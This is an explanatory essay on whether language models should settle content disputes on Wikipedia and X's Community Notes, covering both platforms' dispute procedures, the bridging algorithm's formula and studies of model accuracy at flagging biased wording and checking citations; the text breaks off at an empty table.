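# Should language models act as arbiters in disputes over Wikipedia articles and Community Notes?

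## How Wikipedia and Community Notes settle disagreements

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit in more than 300 languages. Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter, that lets volunteers write short corrections or context for posts and rate each other's drafts. Both depend on people who disagree about facts, sources and wording, and both have procedures for turning that disagreement into a single text that every reader sees. Language models (AI systems such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which train on large amounts of text and can read and write prose) can now do parts of this work, which raises the question of whether they should also settle the disagreements.

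An arbiter settles a dispute with a ruling that holds whether or not the disputants agree with it. A mediator helps the disputants reach their own agreement and cannot impose one. Talk of AI "resolving" disputes tends to blur the two roles, but an arbiter's mistakes do much more harm because editors cannot ignore its rulings as they can a mediator's suggestions. Whether a model judges well is also a separate question from whether it should have the power to decide. A model might judge better than the average volunteer and still be the wrong party to hold that power, for instance because a single company controls it. A fairly weak judge can be useful if it only flags doubtful sentences.

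Between those extremes a model could hold roughly five levels of authority.

1. Flag a problem. The model marks a sentence as slanted or a citation as doubtful, and a person decides what to do about it.
2. Summarise a dispute. The model sets out who holds which position and why, and the disputants take it from there.
3. Propose a text. The model drafts wording that people accept, amend or reject. AI-written notes on X, judged by human raters, belong here.
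4. Decide subject to appeal. The model's ruling takes effect, but somebody can have it reconsidered and overturned.
5. Decide finally. The ruling stands and nobody reviews it.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia where a model approves or rejects edits, operates in the top two levels. Judging whether a model belongs there requires knowing what the human procedures do and where they fail.

### What Wikipedia's editors have to agree on

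Most disputes between Wikipedia editors are, at least officially, about how to apply a few content rules. The central one is neutral point of view (NPOV), which requires an article to represent the significant views published in reliable sources fairly, proportionately and without taking sides. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) divides the policy into tone and due weight. On tone, editors should not state an opinion as a fact ("so-and-so is the greatest") or a fact as an opinion ("Scientists believe that the Earth is round"). Due weight means giving each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources. The belief in a flat Earth, for example, gets no prominence in the article on the Earth, but it can have its own article because of its long history. Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work at the Wikimedia Foundation, the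 non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, consider due weight just as important as tone and often much harder to assess. A reader can spot a loaded adjective from the sentence alone, but needs to know the literature on a subject to judge whether an article gives each view due weight.

Wikipedia also requires verifiability, which means that readers must be able to check a claim against a published source. An editor who knows something first-hand but can't cite it has to leave it out. A reliable source is a publication that editors accept as support for a claim, given its record of accuracy and editorial control. Reliable sources can be biased. A government website, for example, may present only the government's view and still be an excellent source for what that view is. English Wikipedia keeps a summary of past discussions about frequently contested sources, but it has no fixed list of good and bad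 ones, and editors judge each use in context.

On a contentious topic, Wikipedia editors should describe the controversy rather than resolve it or look for a middle position. Even if an AI arbiter correctly worked out which side was right, it would still have to determine how much space each side's published case deserves and how to word it.

*I Beg to Differ* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021) reproduces a dispute from October 2010 over the Wikipedia article "Climate change denial". One editor said the title was not neutral and, four minutes later, moved the article to "Criticism of Climate Change". Another objected that neutrality is not the balancing act of a lazy journalist, and that Wikipedia doesn't lend fringe claims credibility they lack. Editors then argued over whether the opening sentence should describe denial as "attempts to downplay" global warming or refer to "those said to be downplaying"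 it. Better temperature data would not have settled either disagreement, because both were about which wording was neutral.

### The steps of a Wikipedia dispute

Serious fights are rare on Wikipedia. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, measured conflict by looking for pairs of editors who had undone each other's edits by restoring an earlier version of the page, which is called reverting. They gave more weight to reverts between experienced editors, because reverting a newcomer often just removes vandalism. In data from January 2010, they found that close to 99% of English articles had developed smoothly and that a small number of editors fought most of the edit wars.

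Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit is presumed to have consensus until somebody disputes or reverts it. The editors then discuss it on the article's public discussion page, called the talk page. If they can't agree there, they can bring in outsiders in several ways.

Wikipedia's lightest form of dispute resolution is a third opinion, for disputes between exactly two editors. A volunteer with no stake in the article reads the exchange and gives a reasoned view. Wikipedia's third opinion page describes the process as "neither mandatory nor binding". The next step is the noticeboards, public pages where editors interested in topics such as sourcing or neutrality watch for questions. One of them, the dispute resolution noticeboard, offers mediation in the strict sense, in which a volunteer moderator suggests analyses and compromises that the parties can accept or reject.

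The most formal way to settle a question about content is a request for comment. An editor posts a neutrally worded question and invites the wider community to answer it. After 30 days a bot removes the notice, even if the question is unresolved. An uninvolved editor, the closer, may then read the whole discussion and write a closing summary of what the participants agreed.

Participants sometimes vote in these discussions, but the consensus policy gives more weight to the quality of an argument, judged by Wikipedia's other policies, than to the number of people who make it. "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight, and three editors with good sources can in principle prevail over ten without. The closer therefore has to judge which arguments carry weight, and other editors act on that judgement, which makes the closer the nearest thing Wikipedia has to an arbiter of content. This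 also means that level 2 can easily become level 4. If a model only summarises a request for comment, but a tired volunteer signs the summary and posts it as the closure, the model has in practice decided the outcome.

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, thinks the project never made allowance for truly intractable disagreements and has since twisted "consensus" into its opposite by conceding that unanimity isn't required. His complaint about the word is fair, but the alternatives look worse. Requiring unanimity would give every stubborn editor a veto, and a straight vote would favour whoever recruited the most supporters, the kind of recruiting that Wikipedia's rules against canvassing exist to prevent.

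When Wikipedia editors can't reach agreement, default rules decide the outcome. Editors usually keep the earlier version of an article's text, but they often remove contentious material about a living person, whichever side proposed the change. They leave out a disputed external link until there is consensus to include it, and they normally keep a page if they can't agree to delete it. These defaults settle many disputes without anyone ruling on the merits. Editors can reopen a settled question if they have new arguments or circumstances have changed, though challenging a very recent consensus can count as disruption.

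Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors, can issue binding decisions about how people behave and how policies apply to them, but it "does not settle content disputes". Similarly, administrators can block someone for edit warring, but they do not rule on which version of a contested paragraph is right.

According to The Signpost (2012), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, co-founder Jimmy Wales arbitrated all major disputes himself until late 2003, then passed the job to newly founded mediation and arbitration committees. Today, apart from the Wikimedia Foundation's rare legal interventions, nobody on English Wikipedia has level 5 authority over what an article contains, so a model with that authority would not be replacing a human.

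### How many disputes go unresolved

One drawback of this arrangement is that many disputes end without a clear resolution. Jane Im and three colleagues analysed 7,316 requests for comment from seven years of English Wikipedia and interviewed ten people who often close them. Im (2018) released the dataset as *rfc.sql*. About 57% of the requests ended in a formal closure. About 33% went stale, according to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, meaning that the notice was removed without a closing summary or an obvious informal agreement. In the remaining tenth, the participants agreed so overwhelmingly that nobody needed to write a closure.

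The reasons were fairly mundane. Some editors opened with an unclear or deliberately slanted question. Some discussions became bickering too long and tangled for anyone to work through, and some topics were too obscure to interest outsiders. There were also too few closers, especially for long and consequential cases. The researchers suggested tools to help closers organise long threads, to flag persuasive arguments and changes of opinion, and to let several people close a discussion together. These modest forms of help correspond to levels 1 and 2 above.

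These data stop in 2017. A stale request isn't always a failure, since the earlier text stays in place and may be good, but Im and colleagues thought that many of the lingering discussions could have benefited from a formal closure.

De Kock and Vlachos examined 2,520 archived cases from Wikipedia's dispute resolution noticeboard. Of these, 2,134 had ended in a "general closure", often because the parties hadn't first discussed the dispute enough on the talk page. Moderators had marked 237 of the other 386 as successes and 149 as failures, so human mediation succeeded about 61% of the time once it was properly under way. This rate is a useful benchmark for a model mediator, provided the model gets equally hard cases, where ordinary discussion has already broken down.

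### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes uses a formula to make the decision that a closer makes on Wikipedia. Twitter started the system in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and X extended it worldwide in 2023. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors must have used the platform for at least six months, confirmed a phone number and followed its rules. They write notes and rate other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system converts to 1, 0.5 and 0.

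X does not show the notes with the most helpful ratings. It uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours notes which people who usually disagree with each other both find helpful. The core of the method works from the ratings alone and takes no account of a note's wording or sources. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the Twitter team that developed it, give the formula for the rating that rater u will give to note n:

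predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is this rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's viewpoint, f_n, are positions on the same line, with zero in the middle. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i_n, is how helpful people find the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoints would explain. The algorithm fits these values to bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings, then uses i_n as the note's score.

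Nobody enters raters' politics into the algorithm, which places two raters close together on the line if they have rated the same notes alike. The line still turns out to be political. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) estimated positions on it from 133 million ratings and found that 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of the notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

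Wojcik and colleagues showed a note if its helpfulness score, i_n, was at least 0.40, and labeled it "not helpful" if the score was −0.08 or below. Notes in between were labeled "needs more ratings". *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the same 0.40 threshold for X's core scorer, which also requires a note's f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5 to exclude notes too strongly tied to one side.

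A small example shows what the formula does. Let μ be 0.5, let every rater have a leniency of 0, and let there be two camps of raters with viewpoints +1 and −1. Suppose the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0. The values then have to satisfy two equations:

1 = 0.5 + i_n + f_n

0 = 0.5 + i_n − f_n

Adding the two equations gives 1 = 1 + 2·i_n, so i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5. The formula attributes the first camp's high ratings entirely to viewpoint, so the note gets no credit for helpfulness. If both camps rate the note 1, the left side of the second equation becomes 1, and the solution is f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5, which is above the threshold. With these numbers, i_n always equals the midpoint of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.5.

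| First camp's average rating | Second camp's average rating | i_n | f_n | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yes, just |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

The sizes of the two camps do not affect i_n. If 90 people from the first camp and 10 from the second rate the one-sided note, 90% of its ratings are "helpful", but i_n is still 0. Birdwatch's original rule would have published the note because it required 84% of ratings to be "helpful".

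Twitter's researchers compared the two rules in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. People shown notes picked by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people shown no note. For notes picked by the supermajority rule, the figure was 22%. Democrats rated the bridging method's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the baseline selections, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. The comparison used only 38 notes, so the exact sizes should be treated with some caution, but the gain among Republicans is what one would hope to see from a bridging method.

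The real algorithm adds regularisation, a penalty on large values that stops a handful of ratings from producing an extreme score. The penalty on the intercepts is five times the penalty on the viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so the fit explains as much as it can by viewpoint before it credits a note with helpfulness. Laprevotte works out what this means in practice: every note in effect starts life with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness, and

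i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the average rating left over after subtracting μ, leniency and viewpoint. Take the note that both camps rate 1, for which r̄ is 0.5. With 10 ratings its score is only 0.26. It needs 36 to reach 0.40, even though not one person has objected to it. An extra "helpful" rating can even lower a note's score, if it comes from someone on the note's own side, because the fit may then put more of the note's support down to viewpoint.

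The 2022 version of the system also ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It ran the calculation once, dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time or who had written too many poorly received notes, and then ran the calculation again. This removed roughly half of the raters. X has since added more conditions and further scoring models, including some for particular topics and groups of raters. A note's status can change for two weeks after the note is created and then locks permanently. Software therefore already determines each note's status, but it does so using people's judgements of whether the note is any good.

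### What the bridging rule leaves unsettled

In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 85.22% of the notes that called a post misleading stayed inconclusive, and X's ordinary users never saw them. Another 11.97% reached helpful status, and 2.81% reached not helpful status. The share that reached helpful status varied by subject. In the United States, it was 39.0% for notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, but only 6.0% for those about presidential candidates and parties, and 5.5% for those about Israel and Palestine.

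Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that Community Notes "fails by design" to moderate the most polarising content. One could answer that the rule is meant to hold back notes that half the audience finds slanted. I think both are right about the design, because a note's score, i_n, measures agreement across camps and doesn't separately measure accuracy. An accurate note and a partisan attack get the same score if one camp strongly dislikes both.

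Placing viewpoints on a single line also hides some disagreements. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model on 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note two coordinates instead of one. The first coordinate separated left from right. They interpret the second, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding it improved predictions of ratings the model had not used. Two people in the same party can differ sharply on whether to believe official statistics. If both find a note helpful, they agree despite that difference, but a model with a single political line puts them at the same point and gives the note no extra credit for their agreement.

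Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of the notes that also caused little division on the second line, and 11.7% of those that caused the most division there. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, and the researchers leave open whether X should have shown them.

Other notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were still waiting for more ratings and had passed every check in the core scorer except the 0.40 bar. About a third of them, 178,783, had average ratings good enough to clear the bar if they received more ratings of the same kind. Of those that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

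## Models that flag biased wording in Wikipedia articles

Flagging a slanted sentence is the smallest role on the scale above, and it is fairly easy to test. Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, and editors often give neutrality as their reason for a change, so researchers can check whether a model flags the sentences that editors changed for that reason.

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked models to spot biased sentences and then fix them. The models were poor at spotting the sentences but noticeably better at fixing them.

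### Spotting a biased sentence

The sentences came from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which Reid Pryzant and colleagues released in 2020. They crawled 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019, looking for changes that an editor had justified by citing neutrality, and dropped those that only fixed grammar. Each entry pairs the original sentence, treated as biased, with the edited version, treated as neutral.

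The corpus covers three kinds of slanted language. Framing bias is a subjective choice of words, such as "pilfered from" where "based on" would do. Epistemological bias makes a claim sound more or less believable than it should. Demographic bias assumes something about a group, such as that all programmers are men. The corpus does not cover breaches of due weight.

Ashkinaze and colleagues gave 300 of these sentences, half biased and half neutral, to GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium. Their prompts either left neutrality undefined, gave a short list of Wikipedia's rules, or gave a version of the rules that dealt only with language. They tried each prompt with and without ten examples of editors' decisions on the same topic. The 18 combinations of model and prompt produced 5,358 usable answers in 5,400 attempts.

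The models were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best combination in the main experiment, GPT-4 with Wikipedia's rules and no examples, scored 63%. In a further run, GPT-4 scored 64% when given twenty examples with the reasoning spelled out. This is the paper's headline figure, but it is not significantly better than 63%. Neither Wikipedia's rules nor examples of the community's past decisions significantly changed the accuracy of any of the three models.

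The models also erred in different directions. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the sentences biased without examples and 59% with them. Mistral-Medium labeled too many sentences neutral, and GPT-4's errors split about evenly. All three received the same sentences and prompts, so the differences came from the models. If Wikipedia used one of them to judge tone, the choice of model would partly determine how strictly articles were judged.

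The biased sentences that models identified correctly usually contained a word that made the bias obvious, such as "brilliant". Relying on such words also led models to wrongly flag sentences that only reported someone else's loaded word. One sentence said that an advertisement "called obama a hypocrite". GPT-4 flagged this as an opinion stated as fact, although the sentence attributes the opinion to the advertisement, as Wikipedia asks editors to do. ChatGPT 3.5 flagged the word "zionist" in a plain description of Lehi, a Zionist paramilitary group.

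### What the accuracy figure means in practice

Half of the test sentences were biased, but on Wikipedia the share is presumably far lower, and that changes what a flag is worth. Averaged over all models and prompts, the answers were right for 63% of the biased sentences and 53% of the neutral ones, so the models wrongly flagged 47% of the neutral ones. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 edits are biased, or 5%. Then:

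correct flags = 0.63 × 50 = 31.5

false flags = 0.47 × 950 = 446.5

An editor would have 478 flags to check, and about 32 of them, or 6.6%, would be right. If the editor picked edits at random, about 5% would be biased. The flags would also miss 18 or 19 of the 50 biased edits.

The 5% is only an illustration, but a small 2024 project ran into the same problem with real edits. For *Assessing the Neutrality of Edits on Wikipedia*, Porios, Guerin and Schneier collected edits to 62 articles, 53 of them related to the war in Gaza. Porios and Guerin labelled 300 edits by hand as increasing, decreasing or not affecting the article's neutrality, and judged that 25 decreased it. GPT-4 flagged 40 edits as decreasing neutrality and was right about 9. Of the other 31, 20 had no effect and 11 made the article more neutral, so an editor who reverted every flagged edit would have undone more improvements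 than harmful edits.

GPT-4's overall accuracy on these edits was 64.5%, similar to the result in *Seeing Like an AI*, but answering "no effect" every time would have scored about 78%. However, GPT-4 was given only the changed text, while the two labellers also considered the accuracy of the sources and the talk page discussion.

Porios and colleagues trained a small neural network on 250 of the labels, and it did slightly better than GPT-4 on the remaining 50. Its inputs included the editor's username and editing history, which may well help predict bad edits but would be poor grounds for ruling on whether a sentence is neutral. The researchers intended to use the classifier's flags to start talk page discussions, and to tune it to miss some bad edits rather than raise false alarms. That tuning is sensible given the arithmetic above.

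### Newer models, same labels

*Seeing Like an AI* can be criticized for using models from 2023 and 2024. Bayer and Bri called ChatGPT 3.5 "by now rather dated" in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, a research round-up for The Signpost.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, 2026) used the same corpus to test two models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the older Claude 3 Haiku. Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 69.0% on 400 sentences when given a detailed explanation of Wikipedia's rules. That is slightly better than 64%, but the two results aren't strictly comparable, because this study took its neutral sentences from a separate part of the corpus and not from the editors' rewrites.

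With a bare instruction to answer "biased" or "neutral", Sonnet 4.5 scored only 51.75%, because it called 378 of the 400 sentences neutral. It looks useless on that measure. Applying the error rates to the same imaginary 1,000 edits, 50 of them biased, gives a different picture:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy on the balanced test | Flags per 1,000 edits | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
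|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in *Seeing Like an AI* | 58% | 478 | 32 | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, bare instruction | 52% | 37 | 4 | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.5, rules with explanation | 69% | 321 | 34 | 11% |

The prompt that scored near chance would produce roughly a ninth as many flags as the best prompt, and those flags would be about as likely to be correct. It would miss 46 of the 50 biased edits. The estimate for the bare instruction is rough because it rests on only 22 flags. If 5% of edits are biased, the best prompt's false alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 3.6% for half of its flags to be correct.

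Small changes to the prompt had large effects on how strict the models were. The second prompt added a summary of Wikipedia's rules, an instruction to act as an expert Wikipedia editor, and a statement that even slight violations count as biased. With these additions, Sonnet 4.5 flagged 166 of the 400 sentences, up from 22, and Claude 3 Haiku flagged 353, up from 211. Ahamed and colleagues credit the rules for Sonnet's improvement, but they added everything at once, so the line about slight violations may explain much of it. Ashkinaze and colleagues included a similar line in their main prompts, which may help explain why their models flagged so many neutral sentences.

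Sonnet 4.5's errors also varied by field. It disagreed with the editors on 27% of the 81 sentences with political vocabulary and 64% of the 14 with medical vocabulary. The medical figure comes from so few sentences that it could easily be due to chance. The political figure is more reliable, and it may be lower because partisan writing tends to contain the explicit loaded words that models are good at catching.

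Ahamed and colleagues tested no models from 2026, and models have improved a great deal since Sonnet 4.5, so 69% is not the upper limit. The limit may still be below 100%, because each label records what a single editor did on one occasion, and the models had to judge each sentence without the article around it. For example, models usually missed a "biased" sentence that said only that "they" could see a long way over Illinois and Lake Michigan in clear weather. It is hard to say what is biased about that sentence without knowing who "they" are.

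Sentences in the neutral half can still contain biased wording. One editor deleted "awesome" from "awesome freestyle raps" in a sentence about a wrestler but left the word "gimmick". A model that called the edited sentence biased would be marked wrong, even though "gimmick" is arguably biased.

Pryzant and colleagues estimated that about 5.6% of the changes in the corpus had nothing to do with bias. When Ashkinaze and colleagues relabelled that share of the biased sentences at random, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Outright mislabelling therefore doesn't explain the poor scores, though reasonable disagreement between editors might.

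People also struggle to spot biased wording. In a 2013 study by Marta Recasens and colleagues, crowdworkers correctly picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence 37% of the time. That task is harder than answering yes or no, so the figure can't be compared directly with the models' 64% or 69%. We still need a comparison with a panel of experienced editors judging the same sentences. Sonnet 4.5 would be close to expert level if the panel agreed with the corpus 75% of the time, but far below it if they agreed 95% of the time.

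### Fixing a sentence that somebody else has flagged

In the second half of their study, Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4 that a sentence was biased and asked for a neutral version with minimal changes. This task is closer to level 3, proposing a text. They collected 800 rewrites by using four sets of instructions on each of 200 sentences. The sets differed in whether GPT-4 first wrote a critique of the sentence and whether it had an extra instruction to change as few words as possible. Each of these variations applied to half of the rewrites.

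GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. It added or removed about 14 words per sentence on average, compared with about 4 for the editors, not counting common words such as "the". Editors mostly fixed a sentence by cutting words, while GPT-4 added more than it cut. The most restrained instructions raised the 37% to 47%, but GPT-4 then removed only 67% of the words the editors had removed.

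Some of the extra changes were harmless, but others kept the bias they were meant to remove. For example, an editor had deleted "noted" from "the noted photographer Mathew Brady", while one of GPT-4's versions replaced it with "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is longer but still praises him. Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites for invented facts and found none. The most common unnecessary additions were hedges and attempts to present both sides.

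In a blind comparison, 147 American crowdworkers read pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4. They judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. A pilot that let people rate the two as equal found the same preference, with 21% of answers rating them equal.

The crowdworkers' view deserves some weight because Wikipedia exists for its readers. But they judged isolated sentences and could not tell whether a smoother version still matched its source. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that some of the votes were for tidier grammar. Somebody also has to check every additional change. Bayer and Bri suggest that editors may deliberately change little of each other's writing to stay on good terms, even when a heavier edit would be more neutral. In a dispute, a model that rewrites a whole sentence to remove one adjective could easily give the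 two sides several new things to argue about.

### Tone Check

The Wikimedia Foundation has built a narrower tool, Tone Check, and tested it on people as they edited. According to the Wikipedia page *Edit check/Tone Check*, it looks for promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective language in text that an editor is about to add to an article. It uses BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model that classifies text and does not hold a conversation.

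Tone Check is aimed at newcomers and other inexperienced editors, which helps with the base-rate problem. An analysis in October 2024 found that 56% of newer volunteers' additions to English Wikipedia contained "peacock words", which promote a subject instead of describing it. Those additions were 46.7% more likely to be reverted than the rest. Still, editors reverted only 22% of them, so a peacock word is far from proof that experienced editors will object.

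The Tone Check prompt appears while the person is still writing, and they can revise the text or dismiss the prompt and publish anyway. Experienced editors can still revert the edit, so Tone Check stays at level 1. The Wikimedia Foundation's specification also lets volunteers change how confident the model must be before the prompt appears, and exclude types of page such as biographies.

The Wikimedia Foundation began a trial on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025. Its plan, *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, compared people who could see the prompt with a control group who could not. The main measures were how many additions people published without biased language, how many went 48 hours without a revert, and the share of started edits that people published. The Foundation would pause its plans if the prompt cut that share by 20% or more, or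 if it led to more reverts or more blocked users.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* covers the first two weeks. The prompt appeared in 125 of the 1,377 additions that the test group published, or 9%. Writers dismissed it at least once in 57% of the published edits where it appeared. People who saw it completed 66.7% of their edits, compared with 68.3% for similar edits in the control group, so few people seem to have abandoned an edit because of it.

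Reverts fell by 5.3% on desktop and 19% on mobile, compared with control-group edits that would have triggered the prompt. These early figures come from a small sample, and the Foundation said many of them needed more data. When writers revised their text in response to the prompt, the revert rate was almost half the control group's. That figure overstates the prompt's effect, because people who take advice about tone are probably more careful editors to begin with.

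A fall in reverts is also an ambiguous result. In June 2025, about 15 volunteers discussed Tone Check with Wikimedia Foundation staff. According to the Foundation's notes, one worry was that the prompt could steer people away from obvious words such as "iconic" and towards subtler slant that both the model and other editors find harder to detect. Someone acting in bad faith could keep rewording a sentence until the prompt went away. If that happened, editors would miss more of the bias and revert less of it, and the drop in reverts would be counted as a success. To rule this out, experienced editors would have to read a sample of the revised text without knowing which group it came from. After adversarial testing, the Foundation changed the prompt to make its uncertainty clearer, which should at least discourage newcomers from treating it as a ruling.

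The Foundation scheduled Tone Check to become a default feature for newcomers on the three trial Wikipedias in the week of 23 March 2026, and has since marked that step complete. The task of extending it to all Wikipedias is still open.

A related feature called Revise Tone uses the same model on text already in articles. It highlights a passage and invites a newcomer to improve it. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* reports that in a trial on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias, newcomers' completion rate was 38.7% higher than for the standard copy-editing task, and the quality of their edits did not drop. The feature has been available to everyone on those four sites since July 2026. The trial shows that flags can be a good way to give beginners useful work, but it provides little evidence of how often the flags are right.

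### Why due weight is harder to flag

Tone Check shouldn't be expected to judge balance, because its model doesn't receive the cited sources or the rest of the article. The Wikimedia Foundation's *ToneCheck.js* sends the model the new text, the page title and the language, which is enough to catch a word like "iconic".

Suppose an article on a painkiller says, "Two trials found that the drug reduced pain. One trial found no effect." Both sentences are calm, factual and properly cited. The passage is fine if those are the only three trials, but if twenty others found no effect, it badly misrepresents the evidence without containing any biased wording for a model to flag. An editor can also upset an article's balance by deleting an accurate sentence, which leaves no new text to check.

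To catch this, a model would have to find the reliable sources on the subject, judge how prominent each view is in them, and compare that with the space each view gets in the whole article. Each step involves judgements that editors dispute. Johnson and colleagues point out that neutrality on Wikipedia means summarising sources impartially, and the sources may be strongly positive or negative. A harsh paragraph can therefore be neutral. An edit that looks one-sided can also improve an article that leaned too far the other way, so judging edits one at a time is risky even when the model has the sources. During a continuing controversy, the literature may not be settled enough for anyone to say how much space each view should get.

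Judging tone can also depend on the facts. One sentence in the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus said that a clinic offering herbal medicine and acupuncture "can treat" many conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats". GPT-4 suggested "claims to treat", which Ashkinaze and colleagues thought was arguably more faithful to the neutrality policy than the editor's version. But one of Ahamed and colleagues' prompts gives "claims to cure cancer" as an example of biased wording and recommends "is used to treat cancer" instead. Whether "claims" is appropriately cautious or unfairly dismissive depends on what the medical literature says about the treatment, and neither model was given that literature.

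## Models that check citations and rate sources

Editors may disagree about whether a cited page supports the sentence, whether its publisher is reliable, or whether the sources as a whole justify giving a view so much space. A citation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an article on a town says "The new tram has cut traffic in the centre by 20%" and cites the tram operator's website. The website gives that figure, so it supports the sentence, but editors may reject it because the operator wants the tram to look successful. If someone replaces it with a university study that measured a 12% fall, the source is reliable but doesn't support the sentence. Changing the figure to 12% fixes that, but the article could still mislead readers if four other good studies found no change.

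Models are most useful for checking whether a cited page supports a sentence, because a person can usually verify the answer by opening the source.

### How a citation checker works

Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, described an early checker called SIDE, built mostly at Meta. It works in four steps:

1. Write a search. SIDE takes the sentence before the citation, some of the surrounding text and the article's title. It turns them into a keyword search and a second search that looks for passages with a similar meaning, even if they use different words.
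2. Retrieve candidates. Both searches run over a stored copy of 134 million web pages, split into 906 million passages.
3. Compare. A version of BERT, the kind of small language model behind Tone Check, reads the sentence alongside each passage and scores how well the passage supports it. A page's score is that of its best passage.
4. Propose a replacement. If a retrieved page scores higher than the existing citation, SIDE suggests it, and a person decides whether to use it.

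SIDE was trained on about 3.8 million Wikipedia citations to rank the page that editors had cited above other pages from the search. Some of those citations were bad, but the researchers found that the citations were still useful training examples on average.

Petroni and colleagues tested SIDE's flags on a mix of citations that editors had marked as failing verification and citations from featured articles, which are Wikipedia's best. At a strict setting, about 90% of the flags were correct, but SIDE caught only 15% of the failed citations. Flagging citations with short web addresses also worked surprisingly well, because many bad citations link to a newspaper's home page rather than a particular story.

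For the citations SIDE scored lowest, crowdworkers preferred its suggested source 70% of the time. However, they saw only one passage from each source and agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. The researchers rechecked 136 Wikipedia citations in which crowdworkers had found no evidence. Only 41% had none, and 30% fully supported the claim. In a smaller test, 43 Wikipedia users could read the full sources without knowing which one SIDE had picked. They chose SIDE's source in 26% of 106 judgements and the existing one in 16%. Scientific American later gave the figures as 21% and 10%. In both versions, users chose SIDE's source more often than the existing one, but only in a minority of judgements.

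A more serious problem with using SIDE to judge disputes is that it treats the sentence as true and searches only for support. Almost any popular misconception probably has support somewhere among the 134 million web pages it searches. An editor who wants to keep a doubtful sentence could use SIDE to find a citation for it, and nothing would prompt anyone to look for evidence against it. Petroni and colleagues also wanted to detect unverifiable claims, but Wikipedia's citations gave them no examples of contradicting evidence to train on.

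### Checkers that editors use now

Chatbots have made this work more urgent. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organisation, a non-profit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through an AI detector, which flagged 178. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because they contained plausible sentences citing real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, told a panel in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. Ross thought they usually go wrong when tying a particular claim to a particular source.

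Checking a citation is easier than writing one because the model is given both the claim and the source. *Source Verification AI Assistant* (Phlsph7, 2023) describes a script for editors that looks for supporting sentences in a source and quotes them. *AI Source Verification* (Alaexis) describes a newer script that lets an editor click on a citation and choose a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The script fetches the source, and the model labels the claim supported, partially supported or not supported, with an explanation.

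Alaexis reports that the tool catches about 70% of bad citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. Roughly one citation in 20 to 50 had a real problem, so most flags are false alarms, as Alaexis warns users. False alarms would probably be a smaller share of flags on text by beginners, because more of their citations seem to be bad. In a small Wikimedia Foundation sample of 51 claims from people with fewer than ten edits, the cited source did not support about a quarter of the claims. The table applies the tool's error rates to 1,000 citations of each kind, assuming that it wrongly flags 15% of good ones.

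| Citations checked | Unsupported | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
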